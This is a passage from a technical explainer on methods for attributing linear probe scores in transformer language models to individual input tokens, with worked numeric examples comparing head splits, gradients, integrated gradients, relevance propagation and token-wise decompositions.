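Input *m* is entry $d_m$ of the contribution from head $h_m$ in layer $\ell_m$, and $\mathrm{logit}_c$ is the probe's score for relation *c*.

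With several classes, one has to decide which score to split. A token may raise the scores of all classes equally, in which case it has no influence on the decision. Popovič and Färber therefore compare the predicted class $\hat c$ with a weighted average of the others:

$$\Delta W = W_{\hat c} - \sum_{c\ne\hat c}\pi_c W_c, \qquad \pi_c = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{logit}_c/\tau)}{\sum_{c'\ne\hat c}\exp(\mathrm{logit}_{c'}/\tau)}$$

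The highest-scoring other classes get the most weight. A very small temperature τ would leave only the runner-up, and a very large one would weight all other classes equally. Popovič and Färber use τ = 1. Adding the same vector to every class's probe weights changes the attribution of each class score but none of the probe's probabilities. The comparison removes this ambiguity because the added vector cancels in Δ*W*.

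The two attributions then add up the same products in different groups:

$$\mathrm{HeadScore}_{\ell,h} = \sum_{m:\,\ell_m=\ell,\,h_m=h}\Delta W_m\,x_m$$

$$\mathrm{TokenScore}(j) = \sum_{m}\Delta W_m\,\big[\Delta_{\mathrm{att},h_m}(t,j)\big]_{d_m}$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{att},h}(t,j) = W_{O,h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)$ is the part of the head's contribution that comes from source position *j*. Restricting the second sum to one layer gives a TokenScore for that layer.

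Since the parts from all source positions add up to $x_m$, the TokenScores and the HeadScores have the same total, $\sum_m \Delta W_m x_m$. That total is not quite the contrast score, because each class also has a constant. Counting the constants gives

$$\mathrm{logit}_{\hat c} - \sum_{c\ne\hat c}\pi_c\,\mathrm{logit}_c = \sum_j \mathrm{TokenScore}(j) + \Big(b_{\hat c} - \sum_{c\ne\hat c}\pi_c\,b_c\Big)$$

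So TokenScore has completeness for the contrast score once one adds a single term that belongs to no token.

To see what the contrast changes, suppose the probe in the bridge example has two more classes, "located next to a body of water" and "mother", and that the constant for "crosses" is now 0.1.

| | bridge | crosses | river | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class "crosses" | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
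| Class "next to water" | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Class "mother" | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Contrast | 0.10 | 2.10 | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.28 |

The scores of 1.0 and −0.4 give the two competitors weights of about 0.8 and 0.2. "River" now counts against the prediction three times as strongly as before, because it is also the main evidence for the closest competitor. "Bridge" loses half its contribution because it is equally strong evidence for that competitor and for the predicted class. The three TokenScores add up to 1.24, and the constants add the remaining 0.04.

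### How well the probes and the attributions did

Popovič and Färber tested the method on FewRel, a collection of sentences with labelled relations. Its validation set has 16 relation types with 700 sentences each. In the basic test, they drew five relation types and five example sentences for each, trained a probe on these 25 sentences and tested it on other sentences of the same types. They did this for 500 draws with each of five random seeds.

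Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head adds 4,096 numbers, so each position has over four million head entries. That is far too many to fit a probe on 25 sentences. For each relation type, the researchers therefore ranked the entries by how well each one alone separated that type's examples from the rest, and kept the top 3,000.

The fill-in-the-blanks prompt affects both attribution and accuracy, because a word that follows the second name in the sentence can get a TokenScore at its place in the masked copy. When a sentence names the relation's object before its subject, the researchers mask only the object, so that the model still has to recall it and not the subject.

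The table gives the accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 20.

| Probe input | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions of individual heads | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 89.7 |
| Full attention state, not split by head | 83.7 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 75.1 |
| Head contributions from the last token of the first name only | 65.0 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |

In this test, the head contributions, which allow attribution, also give the most accurate probe, but only with enough examples. With one example per relation, they reach only 38% to 43%, while the full attention state reaches 59% to 66%. Existing relation classifiers exceed 97% on a harder version of the task, so the appeal of these probes is that their output can be traced to source tokens.

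The low numbers in the last row show that the final token of the first name does not supply enough information on its own. Popovič and Färber suspect that the labels are part of the cause. One sentence introduces "Jörmungandr, alternately referred to as the Midgard Serpent or World Serpent". FewRel marks "World Serpent" as the subject, but the TokenScores point to "Jörmungandr", and apparently not to the last token of that name. A probe that reads only the marked token misses the information at "Jörmungandr".

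With all 16 relation types at once, the average F1 falls to between 67% and 72%, but scores vary widely by relation. For Llama-3.1-8B, F1 is 99% for "constellation", 47% for "mother" and 40% for "part of". Relations that needed fewer heads to reach 95% of the total absolute HeadScore had higher precision. Popovič and Färber suggest using this head count to judge a probe when labelled test data are scarce. That is reasonable to try, but it is not yet an established diagnostic, because the evidence covers only 16 relation types from one dataset.

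The researchers also used TokenScore to test whether the probes rely on words that are characteristic of a relation. In a sentence about a bridge, the scores were high at "crosses", which states the relation, but also at "bridge", which merely tends to occur with it. For each test, the researchers used the example sentences to calculate how characteristic every word was of each relation, and compared these values with the TokenScores. The average rank correlation was between 0.095 and 0.115. In 5.3% to 7.7% of all errors, the correlation was at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive TokenScore fell on words characteristic of the wrongly predicted relation.

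They conclude that words characteristic of a relation are not the main driver of the probes' decisions. The evidence is suggestive at best. Five sentences give only a rough measure of which words are characteristic of a relation, and a rough measure lowers the correlation even if the probe does rely on those words. Between 47% and 49% of the positive TokenScore fell on characteristic words, but this share is hard to judge without knowing what to expect by chance. The test is also valid only if TokenScore finds the words the probe depends on.

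Popovič and Färber did not test that assumption by removing tokens. They looked at examples to compare TokenScore with average attention weights and a gradient-based method, and judged that TokenScore more often gave its highest value to words that express the relation. The examples are plausible, but a heat map can look sensible and still be wrong about which tokens affected the probe's output.

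Some quantitative evidence supports applying the same kind of split to output logits. Ferrando and colleagues used sentences in which grammar determines the next word. For the choice between "has" and "have", for instance, the relevant word is the head of the subject. In GPT-2 small and several other models, the sum of direct contributions ranked such words higher than gradients or deleting each word in turn did. A variant that also tracks how earlier layers mix the tokens did better when the relevant word was far from the prediction.

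*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that one of the datasets behind that last result had faulty labels, which marked the first subject in the sentence even when the verb belonged to another one. With corrected labels, the variant's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 means that a relevant word always ranks first. A second dataset showed the same advantage over long distances. But agreement with grammar is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since a model can get the verb right by using a different word than a grammarian would mark.

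### What a source position contains

TokenScore assigns each contribution to a position, but the hidden state at that position already contains information from earlier tokens. Chughtai and colleagues warn that their version may mislead in longer texts for this reason, and they saw the problem even in their short prompts. Mixed heads often raised the correct answer above other candidates through the relation tokens, although "is in the country of" does not identify a particular country. The researchers attribute this to information about the subject that had already moved to those tokens.

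Kissane and colleagues give an example using one feature in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, read at the end of the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The direct contributions are 0.52 from "is", 0.31 from "friend" and 0.11 from "Dave". When they repeated the attribution from "is" through the earlier layers, they found that this position was passing on information about Dave. Someone who looked only at the direct contributions would conclude that the feature depended mainly on a verb.

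A source position also gets credit for what the model's weights add there. In the sentence about Jackie Shroff, MLPs at the position of "Shroff" can retrieve facts about the actor that appear nowhere in the prompt. If a later head reads these facts, their contribution goes to "Shroff", although the name only triggered the retrieval.

Scoring each layer separately reduces the difficulty somewhat. A head in the first layer reads little more than the embeddings, so its contributions belong to the tokens at those positions. In later layers, the state at each position can contain more information from other positions.

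### What frozen attention leaves out

The split treats the attention weights as fixed and does not account for which tokens influenced them. Chughtai and colleagues found that the attention patterns of heads that fetch facts from the subject sometimes depend on the relation. In those cases, the relation tokens help determine how much the head fetches, but the split gives them no credit for it.

The three-token example shows how much this can make a token's contribution differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose "river" is removed while all value vectors and all other query-key dot products stay the same. The softmax distributes the attention of "river" over the other two tokens in proportion to their weights, which become 0.29 and 0.71. The score rises by 1.24, from 1.9 to 3.14, whereas subtracting the contribution of "river", −0.3, would raise it by only 0.3.

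For a single head, removing token *j* under these conditions changes the score by

$$\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(s-u_j)$$

where $a_j$ is its attention weight, $u_j$ its value score and *s* the original score without the constant. The result for "bridge" is 0.2/0.8 × (1.9 − 1), or about 0.23. The score goes up, although "bridge" has a positive contribution. Its value score of 1 is below the head's average of 1.9, so the attention it takes up would do more for the class elsewhere. A positive direct contribution therefore does not guarantee that a token raises the score by being there.

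The hidden state of a text's first token cannot depend on later tokens, so a fixed start marker has the same value vectors in every text. Its contribution varies only with how much attention the heads give it, which depends on the other tokens. A high value at the start marker is therefore of little use for understanding the text. In the prompt about Dave, the start marker contributes −0.27, which is larger in absolute value than the contribution of "Dave". Arras and colleagues also saw high values at the start marker in Llama-3.2-1B with a method that freezes attention.

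One can study the attention weights separately. For one path through GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues split the attention score between the last position and a name into pairs of sparse features, one from each position. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variation over 100 prompts built from templates. The result is encouraging but limited to a single path in a small model. The method also gives a second attribution, for the attention score, and there is no simple way to merge it with the first.

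### The part that does not split

Most monitoring probes read the residual stream, which also contains the token's embedding and the MLP outputs. At layer *l*, a linear probe score therefore has four parts:

$$s = b + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t^{(0)} + \sum_{j\le t} D(j) + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{m}_t^{(k)}$$

*D*(*j*) is the direct contribution of source position *j*, summed over all heads in layers 1 to *l*. The embedding belongs to the token at the reading position. The last sum, the MLP remainder, cannot be attributed to any single token.

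The MLPs at the reading position do depend on the source tokens, but they process everything attention has fetched together, through a nonlinear function. Suppose an MLP unit receives 0.6 from "bridge" and 0.7 from "river", subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. Its output is 0.3. With either token alone it would be zero, so there is no unique way to divide the output between them. A model without MLPs avoids this problem. Its residual stream is strictly a sum of embeddings and head outputs, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) points out. However, current language models all have MLPs.

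Popovič and Färber also tried passing each head's contribution through the next MLP. They froze the normalisation factors and the gates, which control how strongly each unit responds, at their values from the normal run. The resulting parts only approximately add up to the MLP's output, so the split is no longer exact. With ten relation types and five examples each, probes on these parts were slightly more accurate (83% to 86%) than probes on the attention contributions (81% to 85%).

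If a probe reads the state after normalisation, dividing every part by the normalisation factor from the actual run keeps the sum exact. But that factor depends on the whole state, so a large MLP output can shrink the contributions of all tokens without changing their proportions.

The honest solution is to report the remainder next to the tokens. Arras and colleagues write the method of Ferrando and colleagues in this way, as a sum of token contributions plus one undivided term for each MLP. *TPA* (2025) keeps similar accounts for the probability of an output word, with separate terms for the embedding, each attention block, each MLP and the final normalisation. For a linear probe, such a statement could look like this, again with invented numbers:

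| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "crosses" | 2.0 |
| "bridge" | 0.2 |
| "river" | −0.3 |
| All other source positions | 0.1 |
| MLPs in layers 1–15 | −0.4 |
| MLPs in layers 16–31 | 1.5 |
| Embedding at the reading position | 0.1 |
| Constant | −0.2 |
| Probe score | 3.0 |

"Crosses" supplies two thirds of the score, and the MLPs supply more than a third. But a heat map that rescales the token contributions to 100% would give "crosses" the full 100%, because it contributes 2.0 and all source positions together also contribute 2.0. Listing the MLPs in at least two groups shows whether large terms cancel. The display should also include negative contributions, although some of the heat maps in Popovič and Färber's paper hide them. If the monitor's threshold is 2.5, the 2.0 from the source positions is not enough to reach it, and a reviewer should know that the alarm also depended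 on processing that the token list cannot explain.

A contrast score can make the remainder smaller, because contributions that are equal for all classes cancel. Chughtai and colleagues found that the MLPs at the last position often raise the scores of many candidate answers, such as the names of several sports, without favouring the correct one. A monitor with a single score has no competing class to subtract, so its remainder does not shrink. One could instead train a new probe on head contributions, as Popovič and Färber did, but its attributions would explain the new probe's score and not the existing monitor's alarm.

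## Following the score back through earlier layers

A direct contribution belongs to a source position, but above the first layers, the hidden state at that position mixes information from many tokens. Each embedding depends only on its own token, so an attribution traced back to the embeddings divides the score among individual tokens. Researchers built most methods for doing this to explain a model's next word, but all of them can start from a probe score instead.

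### Starting from the probe

A linear probe's score *s* has the same form as an output logit, with **w** in place of a word's vector $\mathbf{o}_y$ and an earlier hidden state in place of the last one. To trace it, one runs the model up to the probe's layer, calculates *s* and works backwards. Later layers and positions don't affect *s*, so the trace can leave them out. For a probe at layer 31 of 80, like that of McKenzie and colleagues, this leaves well under half of the network to trace.

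If the probe has several classes, one traces the contrast score. The equivalent for output logits is the difference between two tokens' logits. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), for example, analyses models' mistakes by tracing the wrong token's logit minus an alternative token's logit.

A pooled score is also a single number, so one can trace it directly. With mean pooling, the trace credits "hates" in the sentence about John for its effect on the states at the comma and the later words. Dividing the score over reading positions could not capture that effect. Max pooling is less convenient because the trace starts only from the highest-scoring position and misses tokens that kept another position from scoring higher.

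A neuron in an MLP resembles a linear probe, since its input is a dot product of the normalised hidden state with a learned weight vector. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) traced the activation of one neuron in layer 17 of Phi-1.5, a small language model. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about cold, such as one that gives −6 °C for January, and the method marks the words in each sentence that contributed to the activation. A probe's weight vector is learned from labelled examples rather than during the model's training, but the calculation would be the same.

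### Gradients

Write $\mathbf{e}_j$ for the embedding of token *j*. The gradient $\partial s/\partial\mathbf{e}_j$ is a vector that gives, for each entry of the embedding, how fast the score changes when that entry changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains neural networks, calculates it for all tokens in one backward pass. Gradient × input takes the dot product with the embedding itself:

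$$\mathrm{GI}(j) = \mathbf{e}_j\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial \mathbf{e}_j}$$

In a transformer, gradient × input uses the slope at the current input to estimate how much the score *s* would drop if a token's embedding shrank to zero. If the score were linear in the embeddings, this would be the token's exact contribution. The values add up to the rate at which *s* changes when all embeddings are scaled together. That rate can be far from *s*, so gradient × input lacks completeness.

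Unlike the split over source positions, the gradient also passes through the attention weights. The three-token example with "bridge", "crosses" and "river" shows what this adds. The attention weights $a_j$ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the value scores $u_j$ are 1, 4 and −1, and the score is 1.9. Let $z_j$ be the scaled dot product of the query with the key of token *j*. Raising $z_j$ gives token *j* more attention and takes it from all the others, in proportion to what they have. The derivative of the softmax is $\partial a_i/\partial z_j = a_i(\delta_{ij}-a_j)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $u_i$ and adding up over *i* gives

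$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j} = a_j\,(u_j - s)$$

This comes to −0.18 for "bridge", 1.05 for "crosses" and −0.87 for "river". The three values add up to zero because raising all the dot products by the same amount doesn't change the attention weights. The negative value for "bridge" fits the earlier result that the score rises without that token.

The earlier formula for removing a token from a single head equals this derivative divided by $-(1-a_j)$. The derivative therefore predicts the right direction but too small a change, and the error grows with the token's attention. Removing "crosses" lowers the score by 2.1, twice its derivative. If "crosses" had 98% of the attention and the other two tokens 1% each, the score would be 3.92 and the derivative for "crosses" only 0.08, yet removing "crosses" would lower the score to zero.

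This is saturation, where a function has levelled off at the current input, so its slope is small even though a large change in the input would change the output a lot. In the example, "crosses" still gets credit through its value vector. A token that only helps determine where a head attends, like some of the relation words that Chughtai and colleagues studied, doesn't have this second route and may get almost no credit.

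Saturation is also a reason to trace *s* rather than the probability. The slope of the sigmoid is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.2 at a score of 1 and 0.007 at a score of 5, so tracing the probability would give the smallest attributions to the tokens behind the most confident alarms. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) describes the same effect for gradients of a word's log probability, which approach zero when the model is nearly certain of the word.

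Normalisation is a further difficulty because doubling a vector does not change its normalised version. The slope in the direction of the vector itself is therefore practically zero, and gradient × input uses exactly this direction. Residual connections carry the embedding past each normalisation step, so the attributions do not vanish, but much of the signal can be lost. The gradients of deep networks also vary erratically with small changes in the input. Arras and colleagues show heat maps for Llama-3.2-1B in which gradient × input looks very noisy. For a probe, large values of both signs on words unrelated to the property would be a simple warning sign.

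*Jacobian Scopes* avoids the multiplication by the embedding. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure only how sensitive the final hidden state **y** is to each token, along a chosen direction **v**:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(j) = \Big\|\mathbf{v}^{\top}\frac{\partial\mathbf{y}}{\partial\mathbf{e}_j}\Big\|_2$$

To first order, this is the furthest that a small change in the embedding can move **y** along **v**, per unit length of the change. Computing the product with a single **v** takes one backward pass, whereas computing the full matrix of derivatives would take one for each of the *d* entries of **y**.

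The three variants differ in their choice of **v**. Semantic Scope uses the output vector of a particular word and so traces that word's logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small shift of **y** most changes the whole distribution over next words. Temperature Scope uses the direction of **y** and so traces the length of **y**, which controls how sharply the distribution peaks. Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for sequences of numbers, where the model spreads its probability over many neighbouring values.

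They describe **v** as a free choice, so a probe's weight vector can replace it, and the hidden state at the probe's layer can replace **y**. The influence is then the length of $\partial s/\partial\mathbf{e}_j$. Fisher Scope would also work for a probe with several classes if the probe's weight matrix and class probabilities replaced the model's. With only two classes, the probabilities are most sensitive to changes along **w**, so the two variants would rank the tokens identically.

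A length is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the score, which is a serious limitation when reviewing alarms. In one example, the prompt contains instructions on how to behave, and "deceive" has the largest influence on the logit of "truthful", but it could have raised or lowered that logit. The values also have no meaningful sum. The first tokens of a text can get high values because many heads direct spare attention to them, which is known as the attention sink.

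### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the gradient over a path. One chooses a baseline input **e**′, moves from it to the actual input in a straight line and collects the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}(j) = (\mathbf{e}_j-\mathbf{e}'_j)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial\mathbf{e}_j}\Big(\mathbf{e}'+\alpha(\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{e}')\Big)\,d\alpha$$

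The values add up to the score at the actual input minus the score at the baseline, so the method is complete for this difference. In practice, an average over many values of α replaces the integral.

Suppose someone traces the probability back to a single input, where *s* is 5 and the baseline score is 0. Gradient × input gives 5 × 0.0066, or about 0.03. Integrated gradients give 0.49, the full rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.99, because the path also covers the steep part of the sigmoid.

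Integrated gradients can also divide the output of 0.3 from the MLP unit that received 0.6 from "bridge", 0.7 from "river" and a constant of −1. Gradient × input assigns 0.6 to "bridge" and 0.7 to "river", which add up to 1.3, far more than the output. As both inputs rise together from zero to their actual values, the unit is active only for the last 23% of the path, so integrated gradients assign 0.14 and 0.16, which add up to 0.3. This division is a reasonable convention rather than a fact about the unit, because a different path or baseline would give another.

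Integrated gradients usually starts from a baseline of all-zero embeddings, which seems to work badly for language models. Liu and colleagues traced the logit of "liberal" in a sentence that mentions Columbia. Plain gradients pointed to "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave most of the influence to the first words of the text. Near the start of the path, at α = 0.01, the input is almost the same as no text, and the gradients are large and concentrated on the first positions because of the attention sink. Halfway along the path, function words such as "and" often had the highest values. Most of the path thus goes through inputs unlike anything the model has seen, and the gradients there dominate the average. This is one example, but the explanation is plausible for any model with attention sinks, and it doesn't depend on whether the target is a logit or a probe score.

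With a probe, one can use a harmless text of the same length as the original as the baseline and keep the start marker identical in both, which makes the marker's attribution zero by construction. The attributions then explain the difference between the two texts' scores, and they change with the harmless text one picks. Arras and colleagues object to such choices in general, because without known correct attributions there is no criterion for making them. In the extreme case, the baseline is the same text with "loves" in place of "hates". All other differences $\mathbf{e}_j-\mathbf{e}'_j$ are then zero and "hates" gets the entire drop of 3.5, which one could have found with much less computation by running the model once more.

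Completeness provides a check on the calculation. If the values do not add up to the difference between the two scores, the path needs more steps. The check can't detect a bad baseline, since the sum is correct for any baseline.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the gradient with a set of rules. It starts with the score as the total relevance and works backward layer by layer, distributing each component's relevance among its inputs. Ideally, the total stays the same in every layer, so the values at the embeddings add up to the score.

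For a linear layer $z_k=\sum_i W_{ki}x_i+b_k$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the output:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{W_{ki}\,x_i}{z_k}\,R_k$$

A tiny number in the denominator prevents division by zero. The constant $b_k$ also receives a share, which belongs to no token. In the MLP unit, "bridge" gets 0.6, "river" gets 0.7 and the constant gets −1. These shares add up to the unit's output of 0.3, but they make both tokens look too important, since each token's share is larger than the output they jointly produced.

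Transformers contain operations for which this rule makes no sense. In 2022, Ali and colleagues handled them with a variant of LRP called CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps as constants. Relevance then passes between positions only through the value vectors. Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP also treats the divisors as constants, but it passes relevance through the attention weights as well.

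| Component | How AttnLRP passes relevance back | Relevance that reaches no token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | In proportion to each input's part of the output | The constant's share |
| Activation function in an MLP | Unchanged | None |
| Product of two numbers | Half to each factor | None |
| Softmax | $R_{z_j}=z_j\big(R_{a_j}-a_j\sum_i R_{a_i}\big)$ | Whatever the linear approximation leaves over |
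| Normalisation | Unchanged, with the divisor as a constant | None |

The rule for products applies to an attention weight times a value, to a query times a key, and to the gates in the MLPs of models such as Llama. The softmax rule is gradient × input for that step. It loses relevance, which Achtibat and colleagues accept because a softmax with all inputs at zero still outputs 1/*N* for each of *N* tokens, and no input is responsible for that. Earlier variants forced the relevance to add up and often became numerically unstable. Achtibat and colleagues don't accept the loss for normalisation, where a linear approximation at the current input would assign nearly all of the relevance to a constant. They use an approximation around zero instead, which amounts to treating the divisor as a constant, as Ali and colleagues do.

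In the bridge example, scaled dot products of 0, 0.92 and 0.41 give attention weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. AttnLRP first splits each direct contribution in half. The value vectors keep 0.1, 1.0 and −0.15, and the attention weights get the same amounts, which total 0.95. The softmax rule turns the attention weights' shares into 0, 0.48 and −0.18 for the dot products, so 0.65 of the 0.95 is lost. Half of the remainder goes to the keys of the three tokens and half to the query, which belongs to the reading position.

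| | bridge | crosses | river | Query | Lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP (frozen attention) | 0.20 | 2.00 | −0.30 | – | – | 1.90 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 2.96 | −0.65 | 0.61 | – | 3.12 |
| AttnLRP | 0.10 | 1.24 | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.90 |

In the table, the inputs for gradient × input are the values, keys and query. This method counts the same score once for each factor, giving a total of 3.12 for a score of 1.9. AttnLRP avoids this by halving the attribution at each product. None of the three rows shows that the score would rise without "bridge".

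Because of the halving, the relevance each factor receives depends on the order of multiplication, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) demonstrate in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any factor to zero removes the full 24 in both cases. To see whether this matters beyond arithmetic, the researchers trained small image classifiers with a simplified attention that has no softmax, so that regrouping the matrix products doesn't change the output. The attributions for the two groupings had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary attention doesn't allow this regrouping because the softmax comes between the products, so the experiment does not measure how large the problem is in a language model. It does show that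 AttnLRP's numbers depend partly on how a network is built and not only on what it computes.

You et al. also consider the softmax rule a source of error. When the dot products are large and nearly equal, the attention is flat and the softmax's slope contains little information, even though removing a token can have a large effect. On BERT sentiment classifiers, treating the attention weights as constants produced scores that better matched the effect of masking tokens, at least for short texts. The gain came mainly from the middle and later layers.

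The bridge example also shows a related weakness. Suppose the keys of all three tokens had a common part that raised each dot product by 10. The attention weights and the score would stay the same, but the factor $z_j$ in the softmax rule would be much larger, so AttnLRP would assign −0.35 to "bridge", 3.87 to "crosses" and −2.41 to "river". Large positive and negative values that nearly cancel may therefore be an artefact of the rule rather than a sign that the tokens conflict. A reviewer can check for this by repeating the calculation with frozen attention.

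Running LRP used to require special software for each type of network. Arras and colleagues prove that ordinary backpropagation gives the same result after small edits to the model's code that don't change its output. For a product *ab*, for example, one writes ½*ab* + ½*ab* and blocks the gradient in the second term. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP's rules directly to the graph of operations that the software records for backpropagation, so the model doesn't have to be rewritten.

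Other successors use the rules for different purposes. *RelP* (2025) uses them in place of gradients to estimate how the output would change if hidden states were swapped in from another text, which brings the estimate closer to a total effect. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) focuses on positional information, which influences attention but which attribution to word embeddings leaves out. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's token relevance to reduce a model's errors while it runs.

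### Splitting the hidden states themselves

Another family of methods holds the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed at their actual values, which makes attention linear. These methods extend the split over source positions to earlier layers.

The most direct way is to repeat it. With frozen attention and normalisation, the direct contribution of position *j* through a head is a fixed vector times the state at *j* one layer below:

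$$\mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\;\mathbf{w}\cdot W_{O,h}V_h(j) = \mathbf{r}_j\cdot\mathbf{h}_j^{(l-1)}$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}_j$ works like a new linear probe at the source position, so we can split its score the same way, into the embedding at *j*, the MLP outputs at *j* and the contributions of the positions that *j* attended to. We can repeat this until only embeddings and MLP outputs remain. Kissane and colleagues call this recursive direct feature attribution and apply it to sparse features. They used it to find that "is" was passing on information about Dave. In the sentence about John, the first step gives the comma a direct contribution of 1.1. A second step might split this into 0.8 from "hates", 0.1 from other tokens and 0.2 from MLPs at the comma.

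The recursion can't go through an MLP, so it leaves undivided MLP terms at every position it visits, and these accumulate with each step. If they are larger than everything that reached the embeddings, the trace has failed, which is visible from the numbers. The number of branches also grows quickly. Kissane and colleagues' tool for GPT-2 small lets the user follow them on any prompt, which is useful for studying one surprising score but less so for a stream of alarms.

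ALTI-Logit, the variant by Ferrando and colleagues that tracks how earlier layers mix the tokens, avoids the branches by working with proportions. For every layer it estimates what share of each state came from each state one layer below, based on how much each source position contributed to the attention output. Multiplying these tables of shares across layers gives a matrix $M^{(k-1)}$, whose entry $M^{(k-1)}_{j,i}$ is the share of input token *i* in the state at position *j* on entering layer *k*. The attribution to token *i* is then

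$$\sum_{k}\sum_{j} D^{(k)}(j)\,M^{(k-1)}_{j,i}$$

where $D^{(k)}(j)$ is the direct contribution of position *j* in layer *k*. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the logit of "time". Two positions contribute 10 and 4 to it. If the word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. For a probe, one calculates the direct contributions with **w** and stops at the probe's layer.

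The shares describe the whole hidden state, but a probe reads only one direction of it. If "hates" makes up 30% of the state at the comma, ALTI-Logit gives it 30% of the comma's 1.1, or 0.33, even though the mood that the probe reads there may come almost entirely from "hates". The rest goes to the other words in proportion to their shares, including words that have nothing to do with mood. When the method fails, it will therefore probably produce a blurred heat map, with the score spread across many words. Checking the sum won't reveal this, because the shares always add up to one. ALTI-Logit keeps MLPs at the reading position as separate terms and counts those at earlier positions towards the tokens that make up the state there.

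Oh and Schuler found a way to include the MLPs. Their method replaces each hidden state by a set of vectors, one for each source token and one for everything that comes from constants. At the start, only the vector of a position's own token contains anything. Each layer then processes the vectors separately:

1. Normalisation divides each vector by the divisor of the complete state.
2. Attention mixes the vectors that belong to the same source token, with the actual attention weights.
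3. In the MLP, a straight line replaces the activation function of each unit. It is the tangent at the unit's actual input, so it has the correct value and slope there. Its slope applies to all the token vectors, and its intercept goes to the vector for constants.

At the probe's layer *l*, the vectors still add up exactly to the hidden state, so the score becomes

$$s = b + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}_t^{(l)} + \sum_{i\le t}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{t,i}^{(l)}$$

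where $\mathbf{h}_{t,i}$ is the vector of token *i* at position *t* and $\mathbf{c}_t$ collects the constants.

Oh and Schuler call the decomposition exact because its terms add up to the score at this input. Removing a token would not necessarily lower the score by that token's share, because the attention weights, divisors and slopes would also change. In the MLP unit, the slope is 1 and the intercept is −1, so "bridge" and "river" again get 0.6 and 0.7. A large constant term means that the straight-line approximations leave much of the score unexplained.

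A single probe score can be traced without computing the separate vectors, because gradient × input gives the same numbers if one blocks the gradient at the attention weights and divisors. CP-LRP also gives these numbers if the MLPs use ReLU units, as in the OPT model that Oh and Schuler studied. With smoother activation functions, CP-LRP and the tangent method differ. For SiLU, the function in Llama's MLPs, at an input of 1, CP-LRP multiplies by the ratio of output to input, 0.73, while the tangent method multiplies by the slope, 0.93. Llama's MLPs also multiply two streams together, which Oh and Schuler's formula does not cover, so a user has to decide whether to freeze one stream or split the product between them.

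The separate vectors do help when attributing many scores at once. Oh and Schuler compared their values for next-word probabilities with other measures on two collections of mostly news text, the larger of which had more than 160 million pairs of context token and predicted word. Their values correlated weakly with attention weights and gradient lengths. They concentrated on tokens that raised a word's probability, since those that lowered it were rarer and had no clear relation to the word. Someone reviewing a probe's false alarms would want to know about both kinds of token.

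### Costs and tests

The compute required differs by a factor of about 100. A pass here means a forward or backward run through the layers up to the probe.

| Method | Computation per score | Held constant | Token values add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Nothing | No fixed quantity |
| Jacobian Scopes | 1 forward, 1 backward | Nothing | Nothing meaningful |
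| Integrated gradients | About 100 forward and backward | Nothing | *s* minus the baseline's score |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Normalisation divisors | *s* minus the shares of constants and softmax |
| Recursive attribution | 1 forward, then products for each branch | Attention weights, divisors | *s* minus constants and all MLP terms |
| ALTI-Logit | 2 forward | Attention weights, divisors | *s* minus constants and MLPs at the reading position |
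| Token-wise split | 1 forward with a vector for each pair of positions | Attention weights, divisors, MLP slopes | *s* minus constants |

A backward pass can be fast. In one translation example with a small Llama model, Liu and colleagues found that it took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass, because they needed gradients only for the embeddings, not the model's weights. Memory is often a tighter limit than time, because the backward pass uses activations from every layer. The standard remedy, which Achtibat and colleagues mention, is to store only some of the activations and recompute the rest in a second forward pass. The token-wise split needs the most memory for long texts. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 hidden states per layer, but the split produces about 500,000 separate vectors.

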